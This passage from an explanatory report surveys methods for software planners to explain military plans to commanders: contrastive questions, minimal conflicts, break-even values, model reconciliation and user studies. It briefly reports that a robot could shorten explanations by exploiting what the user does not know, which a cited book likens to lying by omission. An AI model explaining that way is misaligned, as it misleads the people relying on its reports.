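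Borgo and colleagues also tried planning the parts before and after the user's action separately. This solved the truck problem, but in other cases it can lose the context of the question. No single method suits every question, so the software should show the commander how it interpreted the question.

### Stating the difference

Krarup and colleagues' interface colors the actions that differ between the plans and shows each plan's cost, but the user has to work out why one costs more. In the original warehouse plan, Tom finishes the last shelf and then moves to another one, where it does nothing. A user who asks why gets a second plan that omits the move and takes 23.5 units instead of 20. Tom makes the move because it would otherwise block the shelf where Jerry has to deliver a pallet. To find that out, the user has to compare two lists of 13 actions.

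Miller makes this criticism of the field in general, saying that most systems that answer "why not" questions produce an alternative without explicitly using the difference between it and the original. By Lipton's condition, the alternative is only the material for an explanation. In the warehouse example, the explanation would be one sentence, "Tom moves so that Jerry can get to the shelf."

Users of the system noticed the gap too. Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers, mostly students, engineers, software developers and academics, to imagine that they worked in the warehouse and to question the plan until they were satisfied. Ten saw the two plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and ten saw them without highlighting. The group with highlighting asked an average of 5.1 questions, against 3.7 for the other group. They typically chose "somewhat agree" when rating whether the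 explanations were satisfactory, while the other group was typically neutral. But participants still wanted the logic behind each decision, and one would have liked the explanation "in the format of a sentence".

Both groups could ask contrastive questions and see the second plan, so this study tested only the highlighting, not the whole method. It measured satisfaction, not whether participants noticed flaws in a plan. The significance test also appears to have treated each rating as if it came from a different person, which makes the result look more certain than it is with only 20 participants.

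### Starting from a partial alternative

A commander's objection may involve several actions at once. *RADAR-X*, by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, describes a system that accepts a partial plan as the foil, made up of a few actions and their order. In the prototype, a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona, plans the response to a fire, but the researchers designed the system with Navy and space missions in mind.

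In the RADAR-X example, the chief's preferred alternative, or foil, is to send both small and big fire engines, post on social media, and address the press. The planning model doesn't allow both kinds of engine, or both a post and an address, since the press will pick up the news from social media. RADAR-X assumes the chief doesn't know these rules and uses a form of model reconciliation, searching for the smallest correction to the chief's understanding that shows why the foil cannot work. Here one rule is enough, because the whole foil fails if any part of it does. If a foil would work but has a higher cost than the recommended plan, RADAR-X reports the difference and lets the user choose the foil anyway.

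A rejected foil is still evidence of what the user wants, and RADAR-X can use it in three ways. It can look for a workable plan that keeps as many of the user's actions as possible, by giving the planner a heavy penalty for each one it drops. This treats all the actions as equally important, so the planner may drop the one the user cares about most. The system can also show the user each group of clashing actions and ask which action to give up, or list the largest combinations of their actions that would work and let the user pick.

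In the 40-minute example, a commander might enter "satellite and aircraft", which is impossible because the strike would come at minute 45. The planner could keep the satellite and use the missile (0.56), or keep the aircraft and use the drone (0.72). Each plan keeps one of the two actions, so the software can't tell which is closer to what the commander wants. If the commander picked the satellite because the enemy might notice a drone, the 0.56 plan could be better.

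Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether people ask for contrastive explanations when they have a choice. They gave 35 students a simple delivery problem and asked each to choose a plan. The system then recommended a plan that seemed impossible because the researchers had withheld two facts from the students. Of the 32 students who asked for an explanation, only 12 chose "why not my plan?", while 20 chose "why this plan?" The researchers expect experts with strong preferences to ask the contrastive question more often, which is plausible but untested in this study. The result conflicts with the idea that people nearly always want a comparison with their own alternative, unless "why this plan?" implies such a comparison.

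### How long the answer takes

Each answer requires a new plan, so a planner that needs several minutes for the first plan may need several more for each question. Krarup and colleagues measured the extra time for 840 randomly generated questions about 12 standard test problems, which involved space station crews, crate stacking and elevators. The median was under four seconds for every problem. A constraint can make planning faster, because it leaves fewer possibilities to search. In one crate-stacking problem, one question cut the planning time by 245 seconds and another added 117 seconds.

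Those times are for the first plan the planner found, which is often not a good one. To compare plan quality, the researchers let the planner run for three minutes, or six on the slowest problem. In 86 of the 840 cases, it found no plan in that time.

Questions can also build on one another. When the researchers added 12 constraints one after another to each of 30 problems, the planner still solved 20 of the problems within five minutes. The failures usually came from one awkward constraint rather than the number of constraints.

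RADAR-X took 51 seconds to explain why the fire chief's four actions would not work together, and about 30 seconds to find either the clashes or the workable combinations. Valmeekam and colleagues consider this acceptable for missions in which people deliberate before deciding. But the searches go through subsets of the foil, and the number of subsets grows from 16 for four actions to 1,024 for ten.

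Software can save time by preparing answers before anyone asks. In the 40-minute example, it could remove each of the five units in turn and find the best plan without it. Without the drone, the best plan scores 0.56. Without the jammer, or without the aircraft, it scores 0.63. Removing the satellite or the missile changes nothing. These results would quickly give a commander an idea of which units matter, but they would not shorten the conversation. The warehouse volunteers with highlighting spent 24 minutes on a plan with 13 steps.

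### How good the alternative is

The calculated loss from choosing a foil is exact only if the planner finds the best plan for both problems. Suppose a planner that has to use the missile runs short of time and stops at the satellite and missile plan, which scores 0.56. The commander would conclude that using the missile lowers the score by 0.16, when it really lowers it by 0.09. An error like this makes the recommended plan look better than it is.

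Even without the deadline, no plan with the missile could exceed 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the software could report that the best such plan is between 0.09 and 0.16 worse than the recommended one. This range is less precise than a single number, but it is correct and shows that the recommended plan is better.

The alternative a user asks about can also be better than the original plan. Many of the random questions about the harder test problems led to better plans, and in the most extreme case a crate-stacking plan became about a third shorter. Borgo and colleagues argue that a planner can't be expected to find the best plan when a problem involves time and quantities, so it should take account of what an expert user suggests. When the user's alternative is better, the software should report that and offer it as the new plan.

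When the planner finds no plan, it may have run out of time, but the commander may conclude that the suggestion is impossible. None of the 86 failures came with a proof that no plan existed. Krarup and colleagues' interface displays a message that it obtained no plan and leaves the user to interpret it.

The problem is worse when quantities such as fuel or speed change continuously, because then no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* extends the method to such problems and adds questions such as why an action occurs so many times and whether the plan could be shorter. Its web tool, first presented in 2024, works with either of two planners and keeps looking for a better foil. If it has a foil that takes 40 minutes, for example, it can search for one that takes at most 20, and if that fails, one that takes at most 30. When the planner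 finds nothing, a separate analysis in the thesis tries to prove, within set limits, that no plan exists.

### Who thinks of the alternative

The method depends on the user suggesting the right alternative. A plan can be flawed because it leaves out a good option, but a commander who has never considered the missile will not ask about it and so will not learn what it would offer. The online participants mostly questioned what they could see. They asked why an action was in the plan 75 times, and simply asked why one was missing only 17 times.

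In Borgo and colleagues' software, the user picks a step in the plan and sees a list of every other action that would be possible at that moment. The list suggests alternatives the user might not have thought of, but it leaves out any that need earlier preparation. For example, if the planner had recommended the drone and missile, the list for minute 10 would not include the aircraft, because no jammer would be on its way.

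Software can also generate foils itself. A program with no information about the crate-stacking plan's weaknesses generated the random questions that improved it. A short list of different plans, like the one the Swedish planner displays, also gives the commander alternatives to compare. Borgo and colleagues point out that such a list does not by itself explain why the planner prefers one of the plans. But the commander can ask "why not the third one?" without having to invent an alternative.

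The user also has to ask the question in terms the planner can use. Krarup and colleagues' system requires the user and the planner to use the same names for actions and objects, and RADAR-X's speech input relies on the user saying the full name of each action. A question like "why does it take so long?" does not translate directly into any of the seven constraints, so the user has to ask a series of more specific questions instead. An option that is missing from the planning model, such as asking an ally to handle the target, cannot be used as a foil.

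### When the planning model is wrong

Both plans come from the same planning model, so any mistake in the model affects the comparison. In the earlier example, the model omits low cloud that cuts the recommended plan's real probability of success to 0.32. If a commander asks "why not the satellite?", the software will still report that the satellite lowers the probability of success from 0.72 to 0.56. This explanation is faithful, because it reports what determined the recommendation, but it is wrong about the real situation.

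An officer who has seen the cloud can still dispute the 0.9 that the comparison uses for the drone. Krarup and colleagues also accept that a user may go through several alternatives, conclude that the planning model is deficient, and choose their own plan.

Constraints can also compensate for information missing from the planner's model. A commander who knows about the cloud can forbid the drone, and the planner will return the satellite and missile, which is now the best plan. Krarup and colleagues note that such a constraint can come close to adding a missing precondition to an action, but it applies only to the current problem, so the next plan will include the drone again. The display will also show the commander's plan as 0.16 worse than the recommended one, although it is 0.24 better when the cloud is taken into account.

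## How can software explain that the commander's demands conflict?

Sometimes no plan meets all of a commander's demands, so the software has no such plan to compare with the one it proposed. In the 40-minute example, suppose the commander wants a probability of success of at least 0.70, the jammer kept for later, and the strike finished within 25 minutes. None of the four plans meets all three demands. A message saying only that no plan exists would be correct, but it would not help the commander decide which demand to give up.

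A better answer names a minimal conflict, which is a set of demands that no plan can meet together, although dropping any one of them makes a plan possible. With three demands, software can check every combination:

| Demands | Best plan that meets them |
|---|---|
| 0.70, no jammer, 25 minutes | None |
| 0.70, no jammer | None |
| 0.70, 25 minutes | None |
| No jammer, 25 minutes | Drone and missile (0.63) |
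| 0.70 only | Drone, jammer and aircraft (0.72) |
| No jammer only | Drone and missile (0.63) |
| 25 minutes only | Drone and missile (0.63) |

This example has two minimal conflicts. The commander cannot have 0.70 without the jammer, because only the aircraft plan reaches 0.70 and it needs the jammer. The commander also cannot have 0.70 within 25 minutes, because the aircraft plan takes 35. The three demands together are also impossible to meet, but that conflict is not minimal, because dropping the demand to do without the jammer still leaves no plan.

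To get a plan, the commander has to drop at least one demand from each minimal conflict. Both conflicts include the 0.70 demand, so dropping it is enough, and it leaves the drone and missile. To keep 0.70, the commander has to drop both the jammer demand and the 25-minute limit. The commander needs to see both conflicts to make this choice. If the software showed only the jammer conflict, the commander might drop the jammer demand and find that the deadline still rules out every plan.

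### Finding the conflicts

Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, developed a method for problems with more goals than the available resources allow. The software starts with all the goals and calls a planner to check whether any plan achieves them. If none does, it removes one goal at a time, checks each smaller set, and repeats this for every set that fails. A failing set is a minimal conflict if removing any one of its goals makes the rest achievable. The search can also start with no goals and add them one at a time, which suits problems where only a few goals can be achieved together.

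Tests of the method used 1,517 problems adapted from planning competitions, with a budget set at a fraction of the cost of the lowest-cost known plan. With the budget at a quarter of that cost, the most successful version found every conflict within 30 minutes in 1,026 problems. At three quarters, the figure fell to 580, because a looser budget leaves more plans to search. Answering one question is easier than finding every conflict, because the software can treat the goal in the question as fixed and look only for what that goal rules out.

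Explaining that the demands conflict avoids a weakness of showing a second plan, which may differ from the first in ways unrelated to the commander's question. A conflict holds for every possible plan. But to establish one, the planner has to prove that no plan meets all the demands, which is usually harder than finding a plan.

The list of conflicts can also be much longer than the reason behind it. In one test, a card game, a player could finish any two of the four suits but never three, and the software found four conflicts, one for each group of three suits. Eifler and colleagues point out that "only two suits are possible" would be a better explanation, but their software could not produce it. A commander with ten identical targets and six missiles would face 120 minimal conflicts, one for each group of seven targets, but would only need to know that there are six missiles.

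In mathematical optimization, where the planning model consists of equations and inequalities, a minimal conflict is called an irreducible infeasible subsystem. A common way to find one is the deletion filter, which removes constraints one at a time and puts a constraint back only if removing it makes a plan possible. In the example, removing the 0.70 demand makes a plan possible, so the filter puts it back. The problem is still impossible without the jammer demand, so that demand stays out. Removing the 25-minute limit then makes a plan possible, so the filter puts it back too. This leaves the conflict between the 0.70 demand and the 25-minute limit. If the filter had started with the 25-minute limit, it would have found the conflict over the jammer instead.

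So the order of the checks can determine which conflict a commander sees. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes new features of a widely used solver, notes that an impossible problem may have many such subsystems and that the tools generally do not guarantee finding the smallest one. SCIP can also stop before it has removed every unnecessary constraint, which may save time, but giving up one of those unnecessary demands would not resolve the conflict.

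### Using a conflict to answer "why not?"

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, use the same tool when a plan exists but the user would have preferred another. Their software adds two constraints to the problem, one requiring the user's alternative and the other requiring a score at least as good as the recommended plan's. Unless the alternative ties for best, no plan satisfies both, and the resulting conflict contains the reasons the alternative was not recommended.

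If the commander asks "why not the missile?", the constraints would be that the plan uses the missile and that the plan's probability of success is at least 0.72. The conflict would also include the missile's 0.7 chance of a hit and the limit on the sensors, none of which has more than a 0.9 chance of getting a track. Together, these limit the plan's probability of success to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The deadline and the jammer would not appear because they don't contribute to the shortfall. Comparing two plans shows the commander how large the loss is, and the conflict also shows its cause.

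The software displays the constraints as a graph, with a sentence for each constraint and lines between related ones. It usually took less than a minute in tests on project scheduling and on choosing the winning bids in an auction.

An older paper on problems with no solution, *Finding a Useful Subset of Constraints for Analysis*, left explaining the error to "humans or artificially intelligent assistants". Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) give that job to a language model in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*. They report that without the graph, a model can give vague reasons or wrongly claim that the user's alternative is impossible. With the graph, its explanations contained more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors.

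### Loosening a demand

A commander may prefer loosening a demand to dropping it. In *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann explain a conflict by the smallest change to a limit that would remove it. In their example, a Mars rover cannot upload data from two of its samples in the time available, and the explanation is that the upload window would have to open three time units earlier or close one unit later.

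In the 40-minute example, the conflict between the required probability of 0.70 and the 25-minute deadline disappears if the commander accepts 0.63 or extends the deadline to 35 minutes. Accepting 0.63 also resolves the conflict over the jammer. Instead of only keeping or dropping each demand, the commander can lower the required probability by 0.07, or wait ten more minutes and use the jammer.

### Do these explanations help people choose?

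In 2022, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested conflict explanations on online volunteers in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, with 100 people on each of three problems: a parent's afternoon, package deliveries and a Mars rover. Each person chose which goals the plan had to meet, got a plan if one existed, and tried again, earning a bonus for a higher total value. Half could ask why a plan left out a goal and see what that goal conflicted with.

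People who received explanations scored higher on average on all three problems. The difference was statistically significant throughout the parent's afternoon problem and from the fifteenth minute of the delivery problem, but not on the rover problem, which had the most conflicts. The researchers removed anyone in the explanation group who never asked a question, which probably made that group more diligent than the one without explanations, so the benefit may be smaller than it looks.

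Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, then tested whether it matters how people receive the explanations. They recruited 131 people online and gave them 15 minutes to plan a family's day from 19 activities, each worth one to three points. The activities had 224 minimal conflicts, and the best possible total was 27 points. One group of 65 picked questions from a fixed list and received template text listing the conflicts. The other 66 typed questions freely or clicked on suggested ones, and a language model (GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025) replied. The conflicts came from a separate program. The model translated each question for that program and put the result into ordinary language.

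| | Template text | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65 | 66 |
| Average score (of 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the best score | 9 | 10 |
| Average time (minutes) | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Average questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The language model group asked half as many questions, although one of their questions could trigger several queries to the conflict program. They also rated the explanations as significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. But the two groups' scores differed by only 0.3 points, while the spread within each group was over four points. People in the language model group who asked more questions tended to score higher. Fouilhé and colleagues see this as a promising sign, but it could also mean that more motivated people both ask more and score better.

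Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the typed and clicked questions and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not check whether its summaries of the conflicts were correct, and a summary of 224 conflicts has to leave most of them out. The study had no comparison group without explanations. Its participants were members of the public who saw only which activities fitted together, not the plans, so it provides no evidence about whether such explanations help people notice a flawed plan.

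### Prices and break-even values

When several missions compete for the same units, software can explain the allocation by showing how much each unit adds to each mission's probability of success. In the 40-minute example, the best plan with the jammer has a 0.72 probability of success and the best plan without it has 0.63, so the jammer adds 0.09. If it would add more than that to another mission, and both targets matter equally, the planner should send it there and use the missile here. A commander who asks why the jammer is unavailable can then get a short answer, such as "it adds 0.15 there and 0.09 here", without having to study the other mission's plan.

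The 0.09 is a break-even value, the point at which the best choice changes. Break-even values can also show how wrong the planning model can be before the recommendation changes. The recommended drone plan scores 0.8 times the drone's chance of getting a track, and the satellite and missile plan scores 0.56, so the drone plan is best as long as that chance is above 0.70. An officer who sees low cloud only has to judge whether the drone's chance is below 0.70.

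However, each break-even value assumes that everything else stays the same. The aircraft's chance of a hit also has a break-even value of 0.70, below which the missile is better. If the drone's chance fell to 0.75 and the aircraft's to 0.72, both would still be above their break-even values, but the recommended plan would score 0.54, and the satellite and missile would be better.

Optimization software can calculate a shadow price for each limit, which is how much the best score would improve if the limit were slightly looser. These prices can justify a whole plan when resources can be divided freely, as fuel can, and scores rise in proportion to the resources used. The plan is justified because giving any mission more or less would not increase its score minus the value of its resources at these prices.

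Prices can mislead because jammers, aircraft and satellites can't be divided. Suppose there are two jammers. This mission would gain 0.09 from one of them, and another mission would gain 0.12 from both but nothing from one. The best plan gives both to the other mission. That mission would buy two only at a price of 0.06 each or less, but at that price this mission would buy one as well, so no single price per jammer leads to the best plan. A commander told that the price was 0.06 would reasonably ask why a bid of 0.09 failed. It failed because the other mission needs both jammers.

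Shadow prices can also make a useful extra unit look worthless. In the same example, a third jammer would let both missions go ahead and raise the combined gain from 0.12 to 0.21, even though the second raises it only from 0.09 to 0.12. Similarly, with the original problem's 25-minute deadline, one more minute adds nothing, but ten more add 0.09. For indivisible units, the software should recalculate the plan for the change the commander is considering instead of reporting a shadow price.

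Prices also need a common scale. A gain of 0.09 against an air defense radar may be worth more than 0.15 against a truck, so someone has to decide how much each target matters. In DARPA's ACK marketplace, someone outside the commander's organization may make that decision.

### Reasons a supplier keeps secret

ACK lets its suppliers keep information secret, which limits what any of these methods can explain. Suppose the jammer belongs to another organization, which offers only to "blind the radars from minute 15". The software can report the offer, its price and its conflict with a 25-minute deadline, but not why the radars can't be blinded sooner. If the cause is travel time, the commander could ask for the jammer to leave earlier next time. If the cause is another customer, the commander could ask a superior to decide between them. Without knowing the cause, the commander can only accept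 the offer or look for another.

Secrecy can also hide a weakness in the plan. Two suppliers might offer seemingly independent ways of tracking a target that both depend on the same satellite. The commander would count one as a backup for the other, but losing the satellite would remove both. The commander also cannot dispute a supplier's estimate of its own chance of success, whereas an officer who had seen the cloud could dispute the 0.9 for the drone.

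How much of this reaches the commander depends partly on what an offer has to contain. DARPA says the program is still investigating the language of bids and offers. A supplier could, for instance, state how soon it could deliver for a higher price, or confirm that its offer does not rely on the same critical unit as another offer, without describing its methods. Each extra answer would help the commander, but enough of them could reveal what the supplier wanted to protect.

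## What happens when the planner's picture of the battle differs from the commander's?

A good plan can look wrong to a commander working from different facts. The commander may not have heard that a road has reopened, or may have seen fog that isn't in the planning model. Alternative plans and lists of conflicts don't settle this kind of disagreement, because they rely only on facts in the planning model.

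*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the software has both its own planning model and a description of the user's picture of the situation. If a plan is the best one in the planning model but not in the user's picture, the explanation is a short list of corrections to the user's picture that make the plan the best one there too.

One example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. A user who doesn't know this will think the second step is pointless in the plan "pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, put the block down". One correction, that moving requires a tucked arm, is enough to explain the step.

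### Which corrections to give

In the 40-minute example, suppose the commander's picture differs from the planning model on three facts.

| Fact | Commander's picture | Planning model |
|---|---|---|
| Missile's chance of a hit | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Drone's chance of a track | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| Time the satellite needs | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |

In the commander's picture, the plan using the drone and missile scores 0.65 × 0.85 = 0.55, and the recommended plan using the drone, jammer and aircraft scores 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. Both satellite plans miss the deadline. The commander therefore expects the missile and wonders why the planner recommended the aircraft.

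An explanation is complete if no other plan looks better once the user has accepted it. If M̂ is the user's picture after the corrections and C(π, M̂) is the cost of the plan π in that picture, then C(π, M̂) must equal the lowest cost of any plan in M̂. For a planner that maximizes the probability of success, π must instead have the highest probability of success of any plan in M̂.

Listing all three differences would be a complete explanation but would tell the commander more than necessary. A minimal complete explanation is the one with the fewest corrections. Here it has only one, which is that the missile hits with probability 0.7. This correction lowers the drone and missile plan to 0.46, so the recommended plan, at 0.52, becomes the best in the commander's picture. The commander's figure for the drone and time for the satellite still differ from the planner's.

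That explanation can fail if the commander later learns that the satellite needs only 25 minutes. The satellite and missile can then meet the deadline and score 0.56, so the recommended plan looks wrong again. A monotonic explanation stays complete no matter what other differences the commander learns about later. The smallest monotonic explanation here has two corrections, 0.7 for the missile and 0.9 for the drone. The recommended plan then scores 0.72 in the commander's picture, so the satellite's time no longer matters.

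### How the search works

To find a minimal complete explanation, the software starts from the user's picture and tries the smallest sets of corrections first. After trying each set, it calls a planner to check whether the recommended plan is now the best. It begins by correcting facts about actions in the recommended plan or in the plan the user would expect. In the example, correcting only the drone's chance raises the recommended plan to 0.72, but also raises the drone-and-missile plan to 0.77. Correcting only the missile's chance works, so the search stops.

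The search for a monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction. It starts from the planning model and restores the commander's versions of the facts, looking for the largest set of differences that can remain without making the plan look wrong. Restoring the commander's figure for the missile makes the drone and missile look better than the chosen plan, and restoring the figure for the drone makes the satellite and missile look better. Only the satellite's time can stay uncorrected, so the explanation consists of the missile and drone figures. When a set of differences makes the plan look wrong, the search can skip every larger set that contains it.

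Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on standard planning problems, simulating a user's mistakes by deleting random preconditions and effects from a copy of the planning model. In a planetary rover problem, the copies differed from the original in ten places, and the explanation needed one or two corrections. In a delivery problem with five differences, it needed four or five.

The search for a minimal complete explanation takes much longer as the number of differences grows. On the slowest crate-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences, 109 seconds with five, and almost two hours with ten. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* shows that a yes-or-no version of the problem belongs to a class that theorists believe is harder than NP-complete problems such as matching weapons to targets. Chakraborti and colleagues also tried replacing the check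 for the best plan with quicker tests, such as whether every step still serves a purpose. In two delivery problems, this cut the time from about 100 seconds to 36 and produced three corrections instead of five, but an explanation found this way may not be complete.

A planner can also avoid the need for an explanation by choosing the plan the user expects. In the example, that plan is the drone and missile, which is 0.09 worse under the planning model.

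### Tests with people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on students in a follow-up paper. The scenario was a search after a disaster, in which a robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map and a commander outside has an old one.

In one experiment, 22 students played the robot's part and explained 12 routes by marking changes on their teammate's map. The 12 students who only had to show that the route worked and was the best mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other 10, who were also told to use as little information as possible, mostly gave minimal complete explanations. So people can give minimal complete explanations, but they tend not to unless something limits how much they can say.

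In the other experiment, 27 participants played the commander. Each saw 12 maps and had to judge whether the robot's route was the best one or merely workable. Participants earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. The researchers also warned them that they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible route.

Players who asked for an explanation were usually right about the route, and most players strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. Contrary to the theory, players skipped the explanation around 40 percent of the time when the route looked inferior on their own map, and requested one about a third of the time when the route already looked best. The method assumes that users can find the best plan in their own picture unaided, but these players often couldn't, or didn't try. An explanation that is complete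 under that assumption may therefore be too short for a real person.

Despite the warning, the game contained no impossible routes. The robot's map was always the accurate one, so accepting the robot's corrections was always right. The experiment shows that people can understand map corrections and use them to judge a route, but it did not test whether they would notice a mistake in the robot's map.

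The student experiment with RADAR-X, the system for fire chiefs, had a similar limit. Students who asked "why not my plan?" got one of two missing facts and could then request the other, while those who asked "why this plan?" got both at once. Valmeekam and colleagues report that 83 percent accepted the final plan after getting the facts in two steps, against 42 percent after getting them together. The students chose their own question and the groups were small, so the gap may have other causes. The recommended plan was also sound, so accepting it was the right response. If a commander is reviewing a plan that might be flawed, a format that raises acceptance could do harm.

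### When the software doesn't know what the commander believes

Nobody writes down a commander's whole picture of a battle, so the software usually has to estimate it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning for people and robots, describes a method for cases where the uncertain parts of that picture are known. In its example, it is unclear what the commander believes about four things: the two paths, whether the robot can use its hands, and whether it needs them to clear rubble. That gives 2^4 = 16 possible pictures.

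The software then looks for a single set of corrections that works for all 16. It can do this by checking only two extreme pictures, the most restrictive and the most permissive, in which every helpful fact is true and every restriction is absent. A plan that works in the most restrictive picture works in all of them, and if no lower-cost plan exists in the most permissive picture, none exists in any of them.

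The same method applies to several users. Suppose the commander knows the missile's true hit rate but is wrong about the drone's, while an air battle manager knows the drone's but is wrong about the missile's. An explanation for both officers would include both corrections, so each would hear something they already knew. According to the book, such redundant information can annoy people and reduce their trust.

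A planner can shorten its explanation by asking the commander a question first. In one exchange, the robot asks whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. The commander does, so the robot's route is the best one in every picture the commander might still have, and no explanation is needed. The book points out that the robot is also saying less by taking advantage of what the commander doesn't know, and compares this to lying by omission.

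Software can also learn from other people which messages help. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) collected judgments from 45 online workers about a robot's actions in a warehouse, and dropped seven who found nothing puzzling. A simple model trained on the other 38 predicted which steps people would find puzzling after a given message, with an average score of 0.935 on data held back from training. For instance, it predicted that the message "fragile boxes need to be inspected at station #1" would be enough to explain a trip to that station, because people would work out that the box was fragile. This approach depends on the user reasoning like the online workers who supplied the data, which a general may not do.

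### When the commander is right

These methods all treat the planning model as correct. Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with it, to keep the software from deceiving the user with explanations that contradict its own model. But that rule does not make the model itself accurate. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) handles uncertainty about the user's picture, but leaves uncertainty in the planner's own model to future work.

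Suppose the commander saw low cloud, which the planning model omits, and guessed that the drone had a 0.65 chance of getting a track. The cloud is slightly thinner than in the earlier version of the example, and the drone's true chance is 0.5.

| Plan | Planning model | Commander's picture | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, jammer and aircraft | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Drone and missile | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
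| Satellite and missile | 0.56 | Too late | 0.56 |

As before, the software will answer "why not the satellite?" by reporting a loss of 0.16, when the satellite would actually bring a gain of 0.16.

Model reconciliation doesn't reveal the mistake either. The minimal complete explanation corrects the commander's estimate of the missile's hit rate, which makes the recommended plan look best to the commander. The monotonic explanation also gives the drone a 0.9 chance of a track, which replaces the commander's fairly good estimate with a bad one.

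Both explanations leave out the fact most useful to this commander, that the satellite needs only 25 minutes. A commander who knew this and the missile's true hit rate, but still used 0.65 for the drone, would prefer the satellite and missile by 0.56 to 0.52, which is the best plan in reality. The software omits the satellite's time because it doesn't help to justify the recommended plan.

In the example, the planning model has better figures for the missile and the satellite, while the commander has a better one for the drone. Comparing the two pictures shows where they differ, but not which is right on each point.

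### Showing where the choice would change

One way to expose the error is to list the assumptions the choice depends on, each with its break-even value. For the recommended plan, the list would look like this, changing one fact at a time:

| Assumption | Planning model | The choice changes if it is | Best plan then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone's chance of a track | 0.9 | Below 0.70 | Satellite and missile |
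| Aircraft's chance of a hit | 0.8 | Below 0.70 | Drone and missile |
| Missile's chance of a hit | 0.7 | Above 0.80 | Drone and missile |
| Jammer's chance of blinding the radars | 1 | Below 0.875 | Drone and missile |
| Jammer's arrival | Minute 15 | After minute 20 | Drone and missile |
| Target's departure | Minute 40 | Before minute 35 | Drone and missile |
| Satellite's chance of a track | 0.8 | No value changes it | – |

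A staff officer can show the drone's entry to a drone pilot, who can judge whether the chance of a track is still above 0.70 under the current cloud cover, even without an opinion on the whole plan.

The jammer's entry shows a different kind of assumption. The planning model has no probability for the jammer, so it implicitly assumes that the jammer always works. If the aircraft's attack fails whenever the jammer does, the drone and missile become the better plan once the jammer fails more than one time in eight. Software that lists only the numbers in the planning model would leave out this assumption, so it also has to list the conditions that the model treats as certain.

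Break-even values also show which disagreements need settling before a plan is approved. A commander who estimates 0.75 for the drone disagrees with the planning model, but the recommended plan is best at either figure, so they don't need to resolve the difference first. If the commander's estimate is 0.65, it falls below the break-even value of 0.70 and a different plan would be better, so someone should check the weather before approving the recommended one.

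A list of break-even values for a plan with thousands of facts would be far too long to read, and finding each value requires at least one replan. At ten seconds per replan, 1,000 facts would take nearly three hours on one computer, although several computers could share the work. To shorten the list, the software could show only the assumptions that might plausibly cross their break-even values. But someone has to decide what is plausible, and a range based on tests in clear weather would hide the drone's entry on a cloudy day. Showing the source next to each number, such as "0.9, from trials in clear weather", would help.

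### Letting the commander correct the model

Once the commander spots the error, the software should accept the correction and plan again. With the drone corrected to 0.5, the planner would recommend the satellite and missile at 0.56 and show the old plan at 0.40. This is better than forbidding the drone, which leads to the same new plan but still shows it as 0.16 worse than the original.

Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) mention that a user could "negotiate" to change the planner's model instead of accepting the explanation, but their method doesn't cover that. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the user correct the robot's model, built for a wheelchair with a robot arm. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model compares the question with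 the robot's records of objects, the current scene and the conditions for each action, and reports what is missing. If the records wrongly list a drawer as open, for example, the user can reply that it is closed, and the software overwrites the entry.

The researchers tested the software on 40 recorded or constructed household situations, running each one three times. It always determined correctly whether an object was missing from the robot's records. It correctly identified which condition for an action was unmet 79 percent of the time, and suggested a correct fix for a missing object 78 percent of the time. Many of the errors came from names. For example, the robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a dictionary of unusual terms raised the score for identifying unmet conditions from 79 to 92 percent.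 Military databases are full of codes and abbreviations, so software that reads them would probably need such a dictionary too.

Besch and colleagues haven't yet tested the system with users. It accepts corrections only about the current scene, because teaching the robot a new kind of object or action often takes an expert. Similarly, a commander could set the drone's chance to 0.5 for today, but the same mistake would return in the next plan until someone who maintains the planning model added the rule that cloud affects optical sensors.

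Overwriting the model also assumes the commander is right. A commander who is wrong about the missile could raise its hit rate in the model to 0.85 and get a worse plan. The software could reduce this risk by keeping both values, planning with each, and showing whether the chosen plan changes.

In *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose using a language model to judge whether the person or the robot is missing a fact, then giving the fact to whichever one lacks it. They describe an experiment about preparing a dinner party but give no results. Both sides would start with incomplete but correct information, so the experiment would not test what happens when one side believes something false.

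### What no list can contain

A serious objection to assumption lists is that nobody can list what the planning model leaves out. The model in the example has no entry for cloud, so any list that software generates from it won't include cloud. The same may be true of the tools in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment.

The objection is weaker for omissions that change a number already in the model. Cloud, smoke, a tired crew and a dirty lens all lower the drone's chance of a track, so the break-even value of 0.70 covers them without listing them. The officer still has to recognize that the cloud outside lowers that chance, but this is easier than imagining everything that could go wrong with the plan.

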